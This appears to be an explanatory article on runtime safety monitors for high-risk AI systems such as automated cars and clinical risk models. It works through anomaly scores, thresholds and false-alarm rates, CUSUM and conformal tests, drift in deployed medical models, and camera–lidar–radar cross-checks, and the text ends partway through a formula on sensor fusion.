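# Anomaly detection and near-miss recognition in high-risk AI systems, and where deep learning falls short

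## What a monitor has to detect and how it is judged

Some AI systems drive cars, guide aircraft or help doctors choose treatments. Their mistakes can hurt people, and a faulty output often looks like a normal one. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that runs beside the AI model and raises an alarm when the input, the model or the output looks unsafe. Many monitors use anomaly detection, which compares current operation with a record of normal operation. Near-miss recognition is the related task of finding events that almost caused harm, so that people can learn from them before harm occurs.

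The idea of a safety monitor is older than neural networks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list earlier names for it, including "safety kernel" and "safety bag". They say that a monitor must detect errors and trigger a response, such as slowing down or stopping, and that engineers traditionally keep it simple so that it rarely fails.

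### What makes a system high-risk

Engineers call a system high-risk, or safety-critical, when its failure can injure someone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also counts harm to the environment and substantial economic loss. The risk from an AI model depends largely on how the system uses its output. A car's pedestrian detector is safety-critical because its output feeds the decision to brake, whereas a failure in the network that picks the music would hurt nobody.

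The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a more formal test, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the product laws in Annex I, and that product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes biometric systems. Some Annex III systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

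*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that endangers them when it fails. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance in a car as an example because it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly, even though the maker may sell it as a convenience. The same guidance gives an AI system that detects abnormal system behaviour as an example of a safety function, so a monitor that uses AI can itself be a high-risk system.

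The duties that come with this status do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I. How much of the Act binds the maker of a lane-assistance system therefore depends on which section of Annex I lists the law on its vehicle.

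### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test a model on examples that they held back from training. The test is a good guide to later performance only if the training examples, the test examples and all the inputs the system receives in service come from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying mix of situations. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. This assumption fails on roads, where lenses get dirty, clothing changes with the season, and towns put up new signs.

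A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, place and speed, under which it should work. Ferreira and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a camera-based model across its whole ODD, because there are too many possible inputs. For example, describing a street scene by ten properties, such as light, rain and the pedestrian's coat, with only five values each, gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, even before counting changes in the pedestrian's position.

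Conventional engineering avoids this problem with explicit rules. For example, the designers of a factory robot that must not hit people can program it to brake before its laser reading shows an obstacle closer than the braking distance. Nobody can write such a rule for a camera image, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian, so the network has to learn that from examples. Using a laser instead would not help a car much. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, a simple laser signal is not enough to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use.

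Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader for cars sold in Europe to illustrate the different kinds of gaps that remain. A Chinese sign is outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). A rare sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it because few training images contain it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because the training settings with the best overall score left that sign out.

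Familiar inputs cause errors too. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, misclassified about 9% of the test images, even though they came from the same source as the training images. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, add that retraining a deployed model after each new kind of failure is impractical. They present monitors as a complement to testing, which remains necessary.

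### Inside a neural network classifier

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a grid of numbers, the colour values of each pixel. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings the developers adjusted in training until the outputs matched the labels on the training images. The later layers produce the features, a list of numbers that forms the network's internal description of the image. From the features the last layer computes one raw score for each class, the logit. A function by the name of softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

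p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign, and the logits for one image are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Softmax gives about 0.84 for pedestrian, 0.11 for cyclist and 0.04 for traffic sign, so the output is "pedestrian".

Researchers call these numbers probabilities, but nothing in the formula guarantees that the network is right in 84% of the cases where it outputs 0.84. The formula also has no option for "none of these". Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images whose classes do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has to give the dog's pixels one of its existing labels, all of which are wrong.

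A monitor can check a network's input, internal layers or output. Schotschneider and colleagues find a weakness in each approach. Input checks catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable for subtle ones such as rare weather. Checks on the internal layers often need a lot of computing power. Output checks are simple, but networks are prone to confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. No single monitor in their survey covers every kind of failure.

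### Anomaly, model error, near miss and incident

An automated car approaches a crossing at dusk while a man carries a large white board across the road. The board hides most of his body. The image is an anomaly because it differs from the normal street scenes on record. The network labels the man and his board a traffic sign, which is a model error because the output does not match what is there. The car keeps its speed, but the man hears it and jumps back, and the car passes half a metre from him. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, in this case because the man reacted. If the car had hit him, the event would have been an incident, because harm would have occurred.

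Here one thing leads to the next. Each of them can also happen alone:

| What happens at the crossing | Anomaly | Model error | Near miss | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man crosses with his board; the network labels him a pedestrian and the car stops in good time | yes | no | no | no |
| A woman in an ordinary coat crosses in daylight; the network labels her a cyclist and the car stops all the same | no | yes | no | no |
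| A child runs out from behind a parked van; the network labels the child correctly at once, but the car cannot stop in time and the child jumps back | no | no | yes | no |
| The car waits at a red light with every label correct, and another driver runs into it from behind | no | no | no | yes |

The entries under "anomaly" assume that the monitor compares each case with a collection of camera images that includes many children and parked vans. If it used a record of braking force instead, the child's case would be an anomaly, because hard braking is rare. So the same second of driving can be normal for one monitor and anomalous for another.

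Only near miss and incident exclude each other by definition, because a near miss requires that no harm occurred. The AI Act's "serious incident" is narrower than an incident in the everyday sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an incident or malfunction as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of duties that protect fundamental rights. A dented bumper would not normally qualify, and neither would the case of the child who jumped back.

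People use monitors to prevent incidents, but most detectors measure how anomalous an input is. A detector's measured performance therefore depends on which column of the table its developers chose to detect. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to count wrong outputs, but much of the research counts unfamiliar inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A detector usually computes a score for each input, with higher values for more suspicious inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have proposed many such scores. With any of them, the detector can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is wrong (a missed detection).

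Suppose a detector scores four normal camera frames at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three dangerous ones at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If it flags every frame that scores above 0.45, it catches two dangerous frames, misses the one at 0.4, and raises a false alarm at 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three dangerous frames but leaves the false alarm. Raising it to 0.55 removes the false alarm but still misses the dangerous frame at 0.4. No threshold gets all seven right, because a normal frame scores higher than a dangerous one.

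AUROC measures this overlap without depending on any one threshold. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The seven frames form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one dangerous and one normal frame, and the dangerous frame has the higher score in 11 of them, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

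The other common figure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. OOD papers commonly treat normal inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A false positive in these papers is therefore a missed detection, whereas in medicine it is a false alarm.

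Suppose a test has 1,000 normal images and 1,000 OOD images, and the threshold lets 950 of the normal images through, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. If 300 OOD images also get through, FPR@95 is 30%, which here is the share of OOD images the detector missed. Some papers instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class. FPR@95 then means the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR@95 results are comparable only between papers that use the same convention.

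### What happens when danger is rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how often danger occurs. This is a limitation because a test set may be half normal and half OOD, while OOD inputs are much rarer on a road.

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of dangerous frames and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. In OOD research this would be an FPR@95 of 5%, under either convention. In a million frames there are 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 999,900, which makes 49,995 false alarms. Only 95 of 50,090 alarms are real, about 1 in 530. In general, with danger in a share π of frames, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

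πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At 10 frames a second, the camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, of which three or four are dangerous. The detector raises about 1,800 false alarms in that hour, or one every two seconds.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and lowers only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 1 in 530 |
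| 0.1% | 36 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | about half |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | about 9 in 10 |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the frequency of danger itself. If 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, that means a rate of 0.01%, which is 500 times lower than an FPR@95 of 5%. For a competent system, danger is probably rarer than that. If it occurs in 1 frame in 10 million, or about once in 278 hours of driving at 10 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real.

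The table also makes the detector look better than it would be in practice. Engineers lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more anomalies. A good FPR@95 doesn't show how many more, because it describes a single threshold, far from the one a car would need.

The number of false alarms an owner can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only saves the frame for later review, 36 an hour may be tolerable. If it makes the car brake hard, 36 an hour would make the car unusable and endanger the traffic behind it. Ferreira and colleagues describe a graded response for an emergency braking system, which stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. A mild response makes a false alarm less harmful, but the system then has to identify the object, and it relies on the network being monitored to do so.

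All these calculations simplify by treating each frame as independent, but two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If a reflection in a puddle triggers the detector, it will probably keep triggering it until the car has passed the puddle. If false alarms came in streaks of 30 frames, the 1,800 an hour would amount to 60 separate disturbances. That is one a minute rather than one every two seconds, which is still far too many.

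Treating frames as independent underestimates the risk of missing a hazard entirely. Suppose a hazard stays in view for one second, or ten frames, and the detector has a 5% chance of missing it in each frame. If the frames were independent, the detector would miss it in all ten about once in ten trillion times. In reality, whatever hides the hazard in the first frame, such as darkness or an odd posture, tends to hide it in the other nine, so the true figure could be close to 5%.

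The same dependence weakens an obvious remedy, sounding the alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or from 1,800 an hour to between four and five, but it does almost nothing to reduce the false alarms caused by the puddle. It also delays every real alarm by two frames, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres. A per-frame error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a monitor will behave on the road. Developers have to run the monitor on continuous recordings and count the false-alarm episodes per hour and the hazards that passed without an alarm.

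## Anomaly: departure from a statistical record

An anomaly is an observation that departs from a stated record of normal behaviour. To call something anomalous, an engineer has to choose the record, the quantity to measure and the smallest departure that counts.

Statisticians distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies. All three can appear in the average brightness of each frame from a car's camera. A completely black frame is a point anomaly if even the darkest night frame on record is brighter. A dark frame that would be ordinary at midnight is a contextual anomaly at noon. Two hundred frames in a row with exactly the same brightness are a collective anomaly. Each value is ordinary, but a working camera hardly ever produces such a run, so the picture has probably frozen. A monitor needs the time of day to detect the dark frame at noon and a series of frames to detect the frozen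 picture.

Collective anomalies also occur in medicine. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a screening algorithm for diabetic eye disease. Its makers may validate it on patients from many sites, while the hospitals that use it serve mainly one group or have lower-quality cameras. Each image still resembles some image in the record, but the mix of images has changed. Hospitals often do not collect the attribute that would reveal the change.

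### Measuring a single departure

Suppose a hospital runs a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and logs the average score each day. Over a normal period the daily average has a mean μ of 20 and a standard deviation σ of 2. The z-score expresses a new value x as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A day with an average of 27 has a z-score of 3.5. A control chart plots the daily values with two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean (here 14 and 26), and a value outside the limits raises an alarm. If the values are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% fall outside the limits by chance, or about one false alarm every 370 days. Many real measurements take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, so their charts give more false alarms.

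Separate charts miss anomalies that lie in a combination of values. In an aircraft engine, for example, fuel flow rises with engine speed. The Mahalanobis distance D takes such correlations into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements, μ the list of their means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measurement and the extent to which each pair varies together. For two measurements with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

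D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between engine speed and fuel flow is 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, D² is 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4. If speed is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and fuel flow is 1.5 below, D² is 8.55/0.19 = 45. With normally distributed data, D² exceeds 11.8 about as rarely as a single value crosses the three-sigma lines, so a limit of 11.8 flags only the second pair of readings. Separate control charts for speed and fuel flow would flag neither pair, because each reading is within three standard deviations of its mean.

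An isolation forest makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The algorithm takes a random sample of the record, picks a measurement at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It repeats this on each part until every observation is alone. Observations far from the others need few cuts. With the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50, the first cut isolates the 50 if it falls above 13, which happens 37 times in 40. Isolating the 12 always takes at least two cuts, one on each side. The algorithm builds about a hundred such trees from different samples and averages the number of cuts needed to isolate a new observation. A lower average gives a higher anomaly score.

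None of these scores has an obvious threshold when the distribution is unknown. Conformal p-values provide one. The engineer sets aside n normal examples that played no part in building the detector, the calibration set, and computes their anomaly scores. The p-value of a new observation is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as the new observation, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 1% has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This holds for any score and any distribution.

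The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that if nothing is wrong, every ordering of the calibration examples and the new observation is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but consecutive video frames do not. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the sort needed for rare dangers, requires at least 99,999 examples. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that scored its inputs at random would satisfy it while missing almost every anomaly.

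### Detecting a change over time

If the hospital's average risk score rises for good from 20 to 22, the control chart is slow to show it, because few single days exceed 26. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small departures until they amount to something:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

S starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in S. To catch a rise of size δ, engineers usually set k to δ/2. If the values are normally distributed, the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability after the rise to its probability before the rise is (δ/σ²)(x − mean − δ/2). Apart from the constant factor δ/σ², this is what CUSUM adds each day. S therefore measures the accumulated evidence for a rise, and the max in the formula resets it to zero whenever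 that evidence turns negative.

The hospital example uses a mean of 20, k = 1 (half a standard deviation) and h = 10 (five standard deviations). In the series below, the scores rise from day 4.

| Day | Average score x | x − 20 − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 23 | 2 | 8 |
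| 9 | 22 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 23 | 2 | 11 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 10, the seventh day of the rise, even though no single value comes near the control chart's line at 26. To detect decreases as well, the hospital would run a second sum with the signs reversed.

The next table compares the average number of observations before an alarm for a three-sigma chart and a two-sided CUSUM with these settings. The averages hold when values are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation.

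| Size of the shift | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5σ, h = 5σ) |
|---|---|---|
| none (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM needs about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the control chart, even though CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. With one value a day, that is a week and a half instead of six weeks. The control chart is slightly faster at detecting large sudden shifts, so engineers often run both.

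Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, so a degraded model keeps running for longer. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor of clinical risk models in 48 runs with artificial shifts. With the threshold at six standard deviations, the monitor caught 40 of the 48 shifts, after an average of 2.5 windows, or about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. The average delay excludes the shifts that the monitor missed, so it makes strict thresholds look better than they are. In a smaller set of six runs, a threshold of eight standard deviations eliminated false alarms, but the average delay was 5.25 windows, compared with 1.25 at a threshold of four.

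### Conformal test martingales

A CUSUM that runs long enough is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A conformal test martingale limits the chance that this ever happens. It works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the new observations are exchangeable with the record. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. For each observation, the monitor computes a conformal p-value against the record and everything observed since, breaking ties at random, and multiplies the capital by a betting function such as

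f(p) = 0.5 / √p

A p-value below 0.25 increases the capital, and one above 0.25 reduces it. As long as the observations are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1. The function averages exactly 1 over that range, so the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of the capital ever reaching C is then at most 1/C. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

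Suppose the p-values are 0.04, 0.25, 0.01, 0.04, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.16. The capital after each observation is then 2.5, 2.5, 12.5, 31, 20, 98 and 122, and the seventh observation triggers the alarm, although only two of the p-values were as low as 0.01.

The drawback is slow detection after a quiet period. With this betting function, the capital typically shrinks to about four billionths after 100 normal observations, and it has to grow back from there before it can reach 100. Engineers can restart the capital whenever it falls below 1, much as CUSUM resets to zero, but then they lose the lifetime guarantee. Exchangeability is also a strict condition for data from a car. The light changes at sunset, so a martingale on image brightness would raise a statistically correct but useless alarm every evening.

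### Two simple statistics against heavier detectors

More elaborate detectors do not always do better. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple detector on reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The programs balanced a pole on a cart (Cartpole) or controlled simulated robot arms (Reacher and Pusher). The researchers introduced an anomaly partway through each run and kept it there until the end, and the detectors had to distinguish the time steps before the anomaly began from those after.

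DEEDEE takes the last ten values of each measured variable, such as a joint angle, and computes two numbers. One is their mean, which shows whether the level has moved. The other measures how closely the latest value resembles the earlier ones:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window, and s and σ are settings. An isolation forest for each variable turns the two numbers into an anomaly score, and DEEDEE averages these scores. Its closest rival, DEXTER, uses the same design but with 794 numbers per window instead of two. Another rival, PEDM, uses neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then scores the prediction error.

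The table gives average AUROC, rounded, calculated from the individual results in the paper.

| Anomaly | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the observations (12 tests) | 86% | 81% | 62% |
| Noise that changes the actual movement (12 tests) | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Altered actions, body mass or forces (20 tests) | 76% | 79% | 76% |
| Four of these 20: severe changes to actions or forces in Reacher | 67% | 67% | 98% |

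The two statistics match or beat the heavier detectors at detecting noise, and DEEDEE trains in about 2 seconds, while DEXTER takes 20 minutes. Two modern methods related to CUSUM scored 51% to 53% on the noise tests in Reacher, little better than guessing.

The paper's text is more favourable than its results: it says that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but PEDM won one of them, with an AUROC of 87% against 82%. DEEDEE lost more clearly on the four severe Reacher changes. This is probably because an arm that responds wrongly to its commands can still move through ordinary positions, so only a detector that receives the command can identify the movement as wrong. DEEDEE also scores each variable separately, so it would miss the engine whose speed and fuel flow are each normal but abnormal in combination. The tests are small simulations, and the paper reports only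 AUROC, not detection delays.

### Drift in deployed medical models

Drift is gradual change in a model's inputs or performance. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (*A global log for medical AI*, 2025) monitored BEACON, a model in daily use at the University Hospital of Bern. BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care and updates its scores every five minutes. The researchers logged 223,840 predictions for 212 patients over 114 days.

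Noori and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to track the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. They set the allowance, k, at half a standard deviation and the warning limit at four standard deviations. For circulatory failure, the difference peaked at 0.311, which took the sum to 0.231, just over the limit of 0.225. It then fell back, and they think small patient groups probably caused the spike. Only 64 of the patients were women, or about ten per period.

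The limit is also doubtful, because the mean and standard deviation came from only two periods. Even if the values are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The textbook delays and false-alarm rates assume a known standard deviation, so they are of little use for a chart like this one. The pilot shows that a hospital can run CUSUM on a live model, but not that the chart would give reliable warnings.

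A chart of raw outputs also reacts to changes in the patients. If more older people arrive, a correct model will report more disease. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools. For each patient, they estimated the probability p of a positive finding from age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the CUSUM adds ln(2/(1 + p)) for a positive output and −ln(1 + p) for a negative one. If p is 10%, a positive adds 0.60 and a negative subtracts 0.10. A positive adds less when the patient's age and sex make it more likely. The charts signalled drift in three findings for one tool and one for the other. Luis and colleagues ran many charts without correcting for multiple testing, so some of these signals may be due to chance.

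The same problem affects any hospital that tests many inputs every day. Testing 20 inputs daily for 30 days makes 600 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 30 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring, found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift. The population stability index, a popular measure that compares the histograms of two batches of data, gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples per batch.

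Monitors rely on inputs and outputs because the correct answers arrive late. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated such a monitor for a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the distribution of the model's outputs between periods. It detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, but with a 14-day moving window it detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. A long window can therefore miss a change, although a short window gives noisier estimates.

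Some harmful changes leave the inputs almost unchanged. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. A detector that used the correct answers could catch the fall if it received them immediately, but when they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulation, which covered about 34 days.

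In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found a similar fall in the performance of a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at risk of hospital admission or death. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,000 false positives. The distributions of 19 inputs had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

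Much of the fall in the share of correct flags probably came from a drop in the outcome rate. The share of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model kept flagging the top tenth of scores. If the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed at their 2016 levels, that change alone would have lowered the share of correct flags to about 15%. A monitor of the inputs would have raised an alarm, but it would have led engineers to look for the cause in the inputs instead of the outcome rate.

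### Slow drift, old faults and harmless rarities

Many monitors update their record so that they do not raise an alarm at every new season or camera. Suppose a monitor moves its mean a tenth of the way towards each day's value, and the measurement drifts upwards by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The mean trails the measurement by only 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 standard deviations, which a three-sigma chart would almost never detect. After a year the measurement has moved more than seven standard deviations, and the monitor still classifies it as normal.

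Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance. This could hide drift in the same way, unless someone also compares each new record with the original. But if the original record is kept permanently, every legitimate change raises an alarm until someone accepts it.

A fault that was already present when the engineers collected the record causes no departure from it. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of shifted inputs, a software module written for Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. If the mix-up begins after release, the readings jump and any control chart will show it, but if it was there from the start, the record contains the same error and the chart shows no change.

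Noori and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the Bern pilot by comparing the logged scores with what happened to the patients. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even for patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, and the model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a good sign. Its developers had expected such an effect and found only a minor one, but their analysis left out the time points with missing measurements, where the problem was worst. A drift chart would not have revealed the fault, because the model had behaved this way since its first day.

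Conversely, an event can be rare but harmless. Luis and colleagues also checked 898 chest X-rays for unusual images using Hotelling's T² (the squared Mahalanobis distance), and flagged 78. In a breakdown of 66 flagged images, 43 had a badly positioned patient, 12 had image artefacts and 16 showed implants or other medical devices, with some images in more than one group. Bad positioning is a fault that staff can correct, whereas a pacemaker is unusual on an X-ray but doesn't mean anything is wrong with the image or the equipment.

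The researchers set the threshold slightly above the level that 90% of the same images fell below, so the method was bound to flag slightly under a tenth of them, whether or not any were faulty. A statistical record can be used to rank images by how unusual they are, but someone who understands the images has to decide which departures matter.

### Why distances between raw images say little

All these methods need measurements whose size is meaningful, and the pixel values of a camera image do not meet this condition. A greyscale image of 1,920 by 1,080 has about 2.07 million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The ordinary distance between two such images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If a cloud moves away and every pixel becomes 10 levels brighter, the distance is 10 × √2,073,600 = 14,400. If a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels disappears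 and each of those pixels changes by 100 levels, the distance is 100 × √1,000, or about 3,160, less than a quarter of the distance caused by the cloud.

Small movements have a similar effect. If the camera tilts by the width of one fence post, pixels all along the fence switch between bright and dark, although the scene is the same. The Mahalanobis distance could in principle discount such common variations, but its covariance matrix would have about two trillion distinct entries, and estimating it well enough to invert would take more than two million images.

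Detectors for images therefore usually compare a network's internal description of each image, called its features, instead of the pixels. Luis and colleagues ran each X-ray through RAD-DINO, a Microsoft network for such images, and reduced its features to 27 numbers before computing distances. The distance reflects only differences that the features preserve.

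## Disagreement between sensors

A monitor can also compare readings from different sensors that measure the same thing at the same moment. Engineers combine data from several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, for two purposes. It gives a better estimate, because random errors partly cancel, and it provides a check, because two working sensors should roughly agree. These purposes conflict, because a blended estimate no longer shows how far apart the readings were.

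### What each sensor measures

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar and sorts them by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or several causes acting together. The first three rows of the table draw on this review.

| Sensor | What it measures | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
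| Camera | Brightness and colour of the light from each direction; distance only by inference | Darkness, glare, fog, drops or condensation on the lens, dead pixels |
| Lidar | Distance, usually from the travel time of laser pulses | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on the window, surfaces that absorb light, an ageing laser |
| Radar | Distance, speed and direction, from reflected radio waves | Dirt or water on the cover, interference, multiple reflections that create ghost objects |
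| Satellite positioning | The receiver's own position, from the arrival times of satellite signals | Tunnels, tall buildings, jamming, counterfeit signals, a faulty satellite clock |

Two sensors make a good pair if different conditions degrade them. Darkness disables a camera but not lidar. Fog degrades both, but affects radar much less.

Two working sensors can disagree because they are misaligned or because their data are out of sync. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree relative to the camera, an object 40 m away appears 0.7 m to one side. If the camera's data arrive 50 milliseconds late while the car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, the two sensors' distance readings differ by a metre.

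### Early, feature-level and late fusion

In early fusion, the system combines the raw data before any network processes them, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network layers, and the system merges the resulting features before shared layers detect the objects. BEVFusion, a widely used design of this kind, merges camera and lidar features on a top-down grid of the scene. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and a program merges the detectors' lists of objects.

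Late fusion is the easiest to cross-check, because a monitor can compare each sensor's list of objects with the others. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) did this on a test vehicle, running one AI model on camera images and another on lidar data and flagging any mismatch. Feature-level fusion produces only one list of objects. The camera and lidar features behind it have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other means little unless the developers trained the network to make them comparable. An early-fusion system can store the raw readings, but it has no independent interpretations of the scene to compare.

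Late fusion may reduce accuracy somewhat. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones, averaged over the object classes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 66.7% for a late-fusion system, 68.5% for BEVFusion and 72.1% for a newer feature-level design, all on nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Engineers can also run separate detectors alongside a fused one, so that the car uses the fused output to drive while the monitor compares the separate outputs, though this takes more computing power.

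### The residual test

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that another sensor or a model predicts. Suppose the lidar gives the distance to a parked van as 40.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the camera gives 43.0 m, with a standard deviation of 1.0 m. The standard way to fuse two readings with normally distributed errors weights each by the inverse of its variance:

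x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

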